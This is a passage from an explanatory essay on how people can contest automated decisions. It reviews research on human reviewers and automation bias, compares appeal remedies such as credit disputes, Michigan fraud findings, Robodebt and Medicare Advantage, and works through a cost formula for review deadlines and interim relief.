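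De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores displayed for 11,802 reports with the scores the tool should have shown. Workers noticed many scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The social workers who then visited the families provided services in more than half of the underrated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the others.

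Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation, and 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. As with Ruth, a machine had overstated the risk those families posed. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people notice a missed danger than that they clear someone who is wrongly suspected.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did well partly because they could still use the phone call and the county's records, which had the right information even when the score was wrong. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so newer colleagues might rely on it more. The researchers could not test these explanations separately because the fault was an accident rather than a planned experiment. But the explanation about records fits other cases, such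 as that of Michigan's fraud investigators, who often worked from the same averaged wages as the software and had 44% of their unappealed findings reversed.

### Reviewers and biased advice

Lawmakers also want human reviewers to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of whether they do. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran it in 2023 with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers against the clock and played a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. The professionals then saw these people in 12 pairs, as job applicants or borrowers, and chose one from each pair. They earned more if the person they picked had done well.

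One group of professionals chose without help. Another received advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the biased program as often as the fair one. Those who worked without a program tended to favour women, those who used the fair program showed no gender preference, and those who used the biased program favoured men. The fair program did not remove bias based on nationality.

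The professionals chose the applicant with a clearly better grade only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the software's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe them as averse to algorithms rather than subject to automation bias, or blind trust in software. They overrode the fair program partly to suit their own preferences. In interviews, 13 of them put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for more guidance on when to override a recommendation. In the Commission's summary of the work, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

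*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters, gives a more favourable picture. It scored how evenly shortlists treated men and women, with a higher score meaning a fairer list. The AI's own recommendations scored at most 0.699. Recruiters who chose among those recommendations reduced the bias, raising the score to 0.791, close to the 0.813 that recruiters reached by searching without AI. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then also searched by hand. The scores don't measure whether recruiters found the best candidates.

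Giving reviewers better information may also help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that, in laboratory work on parole decisions, people working with AI decided more fairly when they received explanations about fairness.

All these experiments concern approval in advance. None of the rejected applicants could respond, so the studies don't show whether a reviewer who discriminates when reading a form would still do so after hearing from the person.

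### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Automation bias depends partly on when reviewers see the system's advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants and received advice from a supposed AI system either before or after reaching a verdict. When the advice was wrong, participants who had already reached a verdict were more accurate than those who saw the advice first.

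Wrong automated advice can mislead experts too. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. In another experiment the report cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of software. They made worse choices when it gave them a wrong recommendation with a simple, easily understood explanation, so a clear explanation can make a mistake more persuasive.

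An organisation can apply the finding about order at little cost when it reviews appeals. For example, Ruth's bank could have an employee read her invoice and write down a provisional view before seeing the fraud score.

Automation bias is hard to prove in a single case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that a court would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and people often disagree about that. In hiring, for instance, a software developer and an employer may have different ideas of a fair result. The paper argues that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. A rejected applicant will probably find it easier to show that the reviewer lacked time or records than that the software swayed the reviewer's judgment.

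### What real oversight requires

Drawing on work by Sterz and others, the EDPS names four conditions for effective human oversight:

- The system lets the person intervene and override its decisions.
- The person has the information needed to understand and evaluate those decisions.
- The person is genuinely free to override them.
- The person's intentions suit the role, which includes caring whether decisions are fair.

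Formal authority may not satisfy the third condition. In Poland, advisers at public employment offices could change the category an algorithm gave to a jobseeker. But they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

The EDPS also asks organisations to provide enough time, decent working conditions, training that includes examples of the system's failures, and regular outside audits. The 1.2 seconds per refusal that ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors would not count as enough time. Auditors can measure how often reviewers agree with the software, but that figure is hard to interpret alone. Spanish police followed an algorithm's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases, which could mean the tool was good or officers seldom questioned it.

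Airport scanners test staff by showing them fictional images of weapons at unpredictable moments, then telling them whether they caught the threat. A bank could test its reviewers in a similar way by slipping 50 accounts it knows to be honest into their queue each month and counting how many they clear. Unlike an overturn rate, this would measure *h* directly, and it would also keep reviewers alert. The EDPS warns that people become less vigilant when a system rarely fails, which matters more as AI improves. Most of the experiments above used simple models or scripted advice, so they provide little evidence about people who oversee a system that is right 99 times in 100.

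Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe mathematically how much a human can contribute to a computation. If the human can only let the software finish or stop it, they can block its result but not change it. If the human makes the final choice, the software consults them once and outputs their answer. In the most involved arrangement, the software can consult the human any number of times and use each answer in its next step. A route planner might offer a driver one route to accept or refuse, several routes to choose from, or a conversation about stops and departure times. The researchers think a person who can only accept or stop is especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to intervene.

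Their model counts how often the software consults the human, but not whether the human learns anything the software didn't know. The EDPS's conditions are similarly limited for appeals, because they concern people who monitor a system while it runs. An employee could meet all four conditions and still leave Ruth's account frozen if Ruth has no way to send the bank an invoice.

### Humans only on appeal

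Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose that software make every initial decision and that a human step in only if someone appeals. They write mainly about medicine, where experts are scarce and expensive. They also argue that involving a human often makes the initial decision worse, and that patients have information about themselves that the software lacks.

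Psychologists call such a fact a "broken-leg cue", after an example by Paul Meehl. A program may correctly predict that a professor usually goes to the cinema but have no data showing that the professor has just broken a leg. In a system for allocating kidneys, the equivalent might be that a patient is in Hawaii, which is so far from the mainland that organs take unusually long to arrive.

Cohen and colleagues borrow several ideas from American courts. A reviewer could defer to the software on questions it answers well, such as whether a spot on an X-ray needs another look, and reverse only clear errors. If someone claimed that the model itself was unfair, the reviewer would consider the question afresh. A specialist team that handled all appeals about one system could also notice patterns that are hard to see in a single file. Their example is a hospital algorithm that used the cost of past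 care to estimate how much care patients needed. Less had been spent on Black patients at the same level of illness, so the algorithm recommended too little care for them.

The proposal's weakness is that it depends on people appealing. To limit appeals, the paper considers fees, penalties for frivolous appeals and letting reviewers choose which cases to hear. To encourage justified ones, it considers free assistants and payments to people who win. Encouragement seems more urgent, because few patients on private Medicare plans and few of the people Michigan accused of fraud ever appealed. A fee would deter some wronged people as well as frivolous complainants.

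The authors acknowledged that there was little direct evidence comparing such designs. The experiments on advance approval support the proposal indirectly, because they suggest that a human who checks every decision may add errors, but they don't show that a human who hears appeals does well.

### Whether a human appeal seems fairer

People may value human review even if it doesn't improve the result. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which they would rather face. The researchers varied each feature of the systems at random to measure its separate effect.

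| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision, with AI advice or screening | 27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
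| An independent body checks for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued a right of appeal about as much when the system's error rate was 10% as when it was 30%. If they wanted appeals only to correct errors, they should have valued them more at the higher rate. Wang and colleagues take this result as a sign that people value a procedure partly for its own sake, perhaps because it treats them with respect. But they acknowledge that applicants may instead doubt that appeals work in a bad system, or may take the offer of an appeal as evidence that the system makes fewer errors than stated.

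Even when systems wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants, a human's involvement also raised a system's chance of being chosen, by about 24 percentage points. This doesn't prove that people would accept a less accurate human in place of a more accurate machine, because the researchers gave an error rate for each system as a whole, not for the human. They also warn against reading the effects as rates at which people would trade one feature for another.

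People may prefer human reviewers partly because they want to influence the decision. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suggest that people expect a human reviewer to be easier to sway than a program. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives preferred human reviewers more strongly. If human reviewers are easier to sway, articulate people have the most to gain from a human appeal.

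None of this shows that human reviewers decide appeals better than software. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants said a human should nearly always monitor important automated decisions, even though letting people adjust the estimates had made the predictions worse. Older research that Wang and colleagues cite found people judged a procedure fairer if they could speak, even when it was too late to change the outcome. A company could therefore please its customers with an appeals process that corrects almost no errors, so satisfaction surveys are a poor test of a review process.

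Delay is the least studied issue. Wang and colleagues presented appeals that required no time or effort. They cite a study by Lyons and others in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who did it. Job seekers who prefer a human appeal in a survey might choose differently if the human took six weeks and a program took a minute.

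## When speed matters more and when a human does

The table compares the main remedies. "Unknown" means nobody has published a usable figure, and "none yet" means the law is too new to have produced one.

| Case | Deadline for an answer | Who decides the challenge | Relief while waiting | Burden of proof | Contest rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit reports | 30 days, sometimes 45 | Person or program | None | Agency must delete what nobody can verify | Unknown | 79% in a study that helped people look for errors |
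| US electronic payments | 10 business days, or 45 days | Person or program | Bank returns the money if it needs more than 10 business days | Bank must prove that the customer authorised the payment | Unknown | Unknown |
| EU solely automated decisions (Article 22) | None for the review itself | Person | None | Company must show that its staff really decided (Uber ruling) | Unknown | Unknown |
| EU platform workers | Two weeks | Person | None | Platform must give written reasons | None yet | None yet |
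| Colorado refusals | 45 days (August draft) | Trained person, if commercially reasonable | Pause where possible (August draft) | Company must justify refusing a review | None yet | None yet |
| Michigan fraud findings | Accused had 30 days to appeal | Person | Agency could still take tax refunds | In practice, on the accused | 7% | 92% |
| Australia's Robodebt | Recipient had 21 days to explain | Department, then a tribunal | Government could take tax refunds | In practice, on the recipient | Unknown | Unknown |
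| Medicare Advantage refusals, 2024 | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | Insurer, then an outside reviewer | None | Doctor must document the need | 11.5% | 81% |
| Facebook posts removed in the EU | No fixed date; median 0.9 hours | Software supervised by staff | None | Facebook must state its reasons | 9.5% | 35% |
| California customer service (AB 1609) | 15 minutes, or an appointment | Any agent, perhaps without power to decide | None | No rule | None yet | None yet |

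In Michigan and Australia, most cases were settled by deadlines imposed on the accused, and the agencies held a missed deadline against them. Only the American rules on electronic payments firmly require the organisation to bear the loss during a long investigation.

In the three cases with a known contest rate, more than 88 of every 100 decisions went unchallenged. Every Medicare Advantage insurer has the same federal deadlines, yet KFF found that patients or their doctors contested 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser in 2024 and 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals, and the insurers' patients may differ. But the gap is large enough to suggest that an organisation's own process affects how many people appeal.

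### Better decisions, a right to contest, or a human

Huq tested four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and wider harm to society. Huq concluded that none of them supports a general right, and would usually rely instead on a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In the narrow statistical sense, a fraud filter is well calibrated if about 80 of every 100 accounts it scores at 80% belong to fraudsters, but Huq's term also covers due process, privacy and equality. One of Huq's examples is Flint, Michigan, which gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes in 2018 because of community pressure. The people who then chose the pipes found defective ones at a far lower rate.

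In The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese agrees with Huq and expects that people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision. He cites eBay's fully automated tool for resolving disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who use it are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. A buyer with a broken lamp has less at stake than someone who has lost a benefit, but many wronged people mainly want a quick and correct result.

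Lobel (2024) goes further in *Automation Rights* and would sometimes forbid human intervention where machines do better. Lobel's precedent is aviation, where aircraft must be on autopilot to fly as close as 1,000 feet apart vertically. Lobel also gives an example in which automation removes the need to contest. Many people with old criminal convictions are entitled to have their records cleared but never apply, and the legal scholar Colleen Chien has proposed that the state use software to find and clear those records itself.

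Huq also argues that individual appeals can favour the better-off. Huq's Psyche essay, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, discusses the data-driven grades that replaced Britain's A-level exams in 2020. Critics alleged that the method favoured pupils at wealthy schools. If so, appeals would not remove the bias, because nobody would appeal against a grade that was too high. Wealthy families would also find it easier to appeal, and some would win higher grades that their children did not deserve. Huq would therefore have auditors or an ombudsman examine the method as a whole.

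An audit, by contrast, might show that the method underrated 5% of pupils without showing which ones, and a pupil who had improved greatly since the last test would still need an individual answer. This is one reason to want both remedies. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* for an individual right to contest in addition to rules for whole systems. They classify such rights on two scales, from precise rules to open standards and from procedure to substance. Article 22 of the GDPR is an open, procedural right because it provides for human intervention without setting a deadline or guaranteeing a result. California's refund law for food delivery is precise and substantive because a customer whose order never arrives is entitled to a full refund.

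Adams-Prassl (2026) concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the right in Article 22 has achieved none of its aims, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. Adams-Prassl would involve people before, after and above the loop. At Ruth Adeyemi's bank, for example, customers could help set the threshold for a freeze, staff could hear appeals, and an auditor could monitor the whole system.

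Defenders of a human decision often appeal to dignity. According to *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026), humans should keep the final say or a power of review, especially over decisions that affect a person's liberty or life opportunities. A legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, traces the article to the idea that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's evaluation. But the commentary also points out that EU law allows no limit on human dignity, so if every automated decision violated it, Article 22 could not have exceptions. Huq adds that a hurried official who goes through someone's failings may humiliate them more than a program would.

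The argument from new facts is stronger, and Huq accepts that people can respond to new information in a way that a merely mechanical process cannot. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was then refused federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only when someone examined the result. Zoldan's *Due Process and the Right to an Individualized Hearing* (2023) argues that the US Constitution already supplies the principle, since the government must give people notice and a hearing before it takes away a protected right.

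Much of this disagreement depends on where a system's errors come from. If most come from a faulty rule, as in Michigan, an audit will find them sooner than appeals will. If most come from facts the software never received, the people affected have to supply them, so the remedy must be easy enough that they will use it.

### The test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

American courts weigh a safeguard's benefits against its burdens using a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him that he no longer seemed to be disabled. He disputed this in writing, but the payments stopped that summer. He could have a hearing only afterwards, so he sued for the right to have one first.

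The Court weighed his possible loss, the risk of a mistake and the cost of a hearing beforehand, and ruled against him. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so it thought he probably had less to lose than someone on welfare. Most disability cases also depend on doctors' reports, which an official can judge on paper. The Court feared that nearly everyone would demand a hearing if payments continued until it took place. Because welfare budgets are limited, the expense might "come out of the pockets of the deserving".

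Eldridge's side pointed out that 58.6% of appeals at the hearing stage succeeded. The government preferred 3.3%, which is those reversals as a share of all decisions to refuse or stop benefits. The Court used 12.2%, which also includes cases the agency reversed on an earlier reconsideration, and called this the overall rate of error. But that figure counts every decision that was never appealed as correct.

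The Court acknowledged that more than a year could pass between the last payment and a decision after a hearing, and that this could cause significant hardship. Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that, because of the wait, a lender had foreclosed on Eldridge's family home, the furniture had been repossessed, and Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

The test also judges a procedure by typical cases, "not the rare exceptions", so a procedure could pass and still reach the wrong result for Ruth every time, because her honest payments look like a fraudster's.

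### A formula for the cost of mistakes

The three things that the Court weighed can be written as a sum. Suppose an organisation makes *N* decisions against people, and a share *e* of them are wrong. A share *a* of the wronged people contest, and each has a chance *r* of getting the decision corrected. They lose *h* a day for the *t* days until the correction. A wronged person who never gets a correction loses *H*. Each review costs *c*, and a share *b* of the people whom the organisation rightly refused also ask for one. The total cost is:

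*N* × [*e* × (*a* × *r* × *h* × *t* + (1 − *a* × *r*) × *H*) + *c* × (*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*)]

The first half is the harm to wronged people, with and without a correction. The second half is the cost of the reviews.

In a hypothetical example, a lender refuses 100,000 people, 2,000 of them (2%) wrongly. Each person wrongly refused loses $50 a day until the lender corrects the mistake, or $3,000 if it never does. One in a hundred of those rightly refused also contests the decision, which adds 980 reviews.

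| | Program | Slow human review | Fast human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wronged people who contest (*a*) | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of a correction (*r*) | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Days until the correction (*t*) | 2 | 30 | 7 |
| Cost of each review (*c*) | $1 | $40 | $40 |
| Wronged people who get a correction | 600 | 320 | 800 |
| Harm while they wait | $60,000 | $480,000 | $280,000 |
| Harm to wronged people who get no correction | $4,200,000 | $5,040,000 | $3,600,000 |
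| Cost of reviews | $1,980 | $55,200 | $79,200 |
| Total | $4.26 million | $5.58 million | $3.96 million |

The example assumes that fewer people contest when an answer takes a month, and that a person corrects more mistakes because applicants can send new evidence. The experiments on reviewers give little reason to expect 80% without new evidence.

People who never get a correction account for at least nine-tenths of the total in every column, so the contest rate matters more than the waiting time. If the slow reviewers answered in seven days but still only 20% of wronged people contested, the total would fall by $368,000. Also raising the contest rate to 50% would save another $1.25 million.

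The lender pays only for the reviews, so it would rank the options differently. Slow human review costs it less than fast review because fewer people ask for it. A lender that cared only about its own budget would have no reason to make contesting easier.

### Inputs that change the ranking

Fast human review beats the program by about $303,000, and a moderate change to a single input can reverse that.

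| Input | Value in the example | The program becomes cheaper when the input is |
|---|---|---|
| Days that human review takes | 7 | above 14.6 |
| Program's chance of correcting a mistake | 60% | above 70% |
| Harm per day of waiting | $50 | above $119 |
| Harm if nobody corrects the mistake | $3,000 | below $1,490 |
| Cost of each human review | $40 | above $193 |
| Rightly refused people who contest | 1% | above 8.9% |
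| Share of refusals that are wrong | 2% | below 0.23% |

Advances in AI could change several of these inputs in the program's favour. Better software should make fewer mistakes and correct more of those that people contest. AI agents can also write appeals for people with no case, which would make human review more expensive. A lender should therefore recheck the comparison regularly.

Combining the program with human review works better than using either alone. Suppose the program answers everyone within two days and passes every challenge it rejects to a person, who takes another seven days. If the program corrects 600 of the 1,000 wrong decisions that people contest and the reviewers correct 200 more, the total falls to $3.81 million. Most people with a simple data error get their answer within two days, and the reviewers have 600 fewer files to read.

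### Costs outside the formula

The formula leaves out the cost of reversing correct refusals. Suppose the reviewers mistakenly approve 10% of the 980 rightly refused people who contest, the program mistakenly approves 2%, and each such loan costs the lender $4,000. These mistakes add $392,000 to the cost of fast human review and $78,400 to the cost of the program, which makes the program slightly cheaper overall.

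It also ignores who gets the corrections, which is Huq's objection to individual appeals. Suppose half of the 2,000 wronged people are well off and 80% of them contest, while the other half are poor and 20% of them contest. The average contest rate is still 50% and the total number of corrections is the same, but fast human review corrects 640 mistakes for the well-off and 160 for the poor. Losing $50 a day probably also hurts the poor more.

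People don't agree on what dignity is worth in money, but the formula can be used to estimate how much it costs to prefer a human. If the program corrected 75% of the mistakes that people contested, it would come out about $132,000 ahead of fast human review. Choosing the human anyway would cost about $67 for each person who contests. Some lawmakers might consider that worth paying in an eviction case but not in a dispute over a parcel.

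Reviews can also help the organisation make fewer errors. If the appeals helped the lender reduce its error rate from 2% to 1.9%, it would wrong 100 fewer people in the next 100,000 refusals. Under fast human review this would save about $196,000, more than twice what the reviews cost. The lender gets this benefit only if reviewers record what went wrong.

### Deadlines and relief while people wait

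The more each day of waiting costs, the shorter the deadline for a human review should be. With the other inputs unchanged, human review is better than the program if it takes no more than about 67 days when waiting costs $10 a day, 15 days at $50 and 6 days at $150. The EU's two-week limit for platform workers therefore looks reasonable for someone who drives one evening a week, but too long for someone who drives full time.

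Fanni, Steinkogler and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing human agency through redress in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, want a legal right to contest or rectify an AI-enabled decision swiftly. They compare it to returning a faulty radio to the manufacturer for a replacement. But speed can also cause mistakes when software judges an event before it is over. Susser (2022), in *Decision Time*, imagines a post in which someone angrily threatens to kill a friend. Later posts reveal that the friend had lured the writer to a surprise party. Susser also warns that faster decisions can shift the burden to another part of the process. If a platform saves a minute by removing the post at once, the writer may spend an hour getting it back. Corrections can therefore have a short deadline even if first decisions are made more slowly, provided that waiting puts nobody in danger.

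People can tolerate a longer deadline if they get relief while they wait. American credit card customers typically don't have to pay a disputed charge, or the interest on it, while the card company investigates, according to Capital One's *What is the Fair Credit Billing Act (FCBA)?*. Redo's *The Fair Credit Billing Act, and your warning* explains that the company can take two billing cycles, up to 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Customers can wait that long because they still have the money, whereas 90 days without a wage would ruin many people.

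Relief is most worthwhile when most challenges are justified. Suppose the organisation in the example had stopped paying people $50 a day instead of refusing them loans. If it kept paying during a seven-day review, it would pay $350,000 to the 1,000 wronged people who contested and $343,000 to the 980 others, whom it didn't owe. A 30-day review would cost over four times as much, which gives the organisation a reason to hurry. The case for full relief is much clearer for nursing-facility refusals, where almost every appeal succeeds. When a bank suspects fraud, partial relief, such as letting Ruth pay her rent, is safer.

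### Missed deadlines and reviewers with authority

A deadline has little effect if the organisation faces no consequence for missing it. American credit agencies must delete a disputed entry that nobody verifies in time. Lawmakers could extend this automatic reversal to other decisions that are easy to undo, such as removing a post or imposing a small charge. Automatic reversal would be dangerous for frozen accounts, because criminals could flood a bank with appeals until it missed some deadlines. For these accounts, a missed deadline could instead trigger partial relief and send the case to an outside body.

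Automatic reversal also tempts organisations to reject challenges quickly without looking at them, as Bank of America did with fraud claims. Reviewers therefore need the time, information and authority to disagree. In Britain, the 2025 Act's safeguards depend on an undefined degree of human involvement, and critics cited in *Unequal Uncertainty* say this encourages token reviews. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends that companies keep their appeal unit separate from the staff who made the original decision, and that people be able to take their case on to an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator.

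Appeal results in American health insurance give some support for outside checks. Medicare Advantage, which has automatic outside review, had an overturn rate of 67% in 2025. According to KFF, the rate was 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. Neither has automatic outside review. Patients and treatments also differ between the programs, so the review may explain only part of the gap.

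The remedy should also fit the kind of mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes between demands for review, correction, reconsideration and a rerun of the procedure. A program can handle a data error alone. If the applicant sends a new fact, a program can reassess the application first, but a person should look at the case before the organisation rejects it. A complaint about the rule itself should go to specialists who can change it.

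People can choose how to contest a decision only if they know why it went against them. Telling them how confident the model was would also help, because a refusal made with 51% confidence is easier to dispute than one made with 99%. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* concludes that explanations are legally necessary but not enough without genuine human oversight and rights to challenge the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues question whether an organisation that cannot help people contest a decision should automate it.

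### Published rates and corrections for everyone

Organisations should publish counts as well as percentages. KFF notes that when an American health insurer reports that 0% of appeals succeeded, it may have rejected every appeal or received none. A useful report would give the numbers of adverse decisions, challenges and reversals, and the waiting times, including the longest. It would also estimate the error rate from a random sample of uncontested decisions. Breaking down the contest rate by income or region would show whether appeals mainly help the better-off.

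The largest gains in the example come from correcting the cases of people who never contest. Under the combined system, these 1,000 people and the 200 whose challenges fail account for $3.6 million of the $3.81 million in total losses. If the appeals expose one fault that also affected 500 of those who never contested, and the lender corrects all 500 cases within 30 days, each of those people loses $1,500 instead of $3,000. That saves $750,000, more than twice the gap between fast human review and the program.

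Courts can force such corrections. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) calls the class action the law's basic answer to large-scale harm, and argues that the rules for such suits will strongly affect whether AI policy succeeds. But the Robodebt and Equifax settlements came years after the errors. When an organisation reverses a decision because of a faulty rule or shared data error, a law could require it to search its records for the same fault and correct every affected case by a fixed date, without waiting for anyone to apply.
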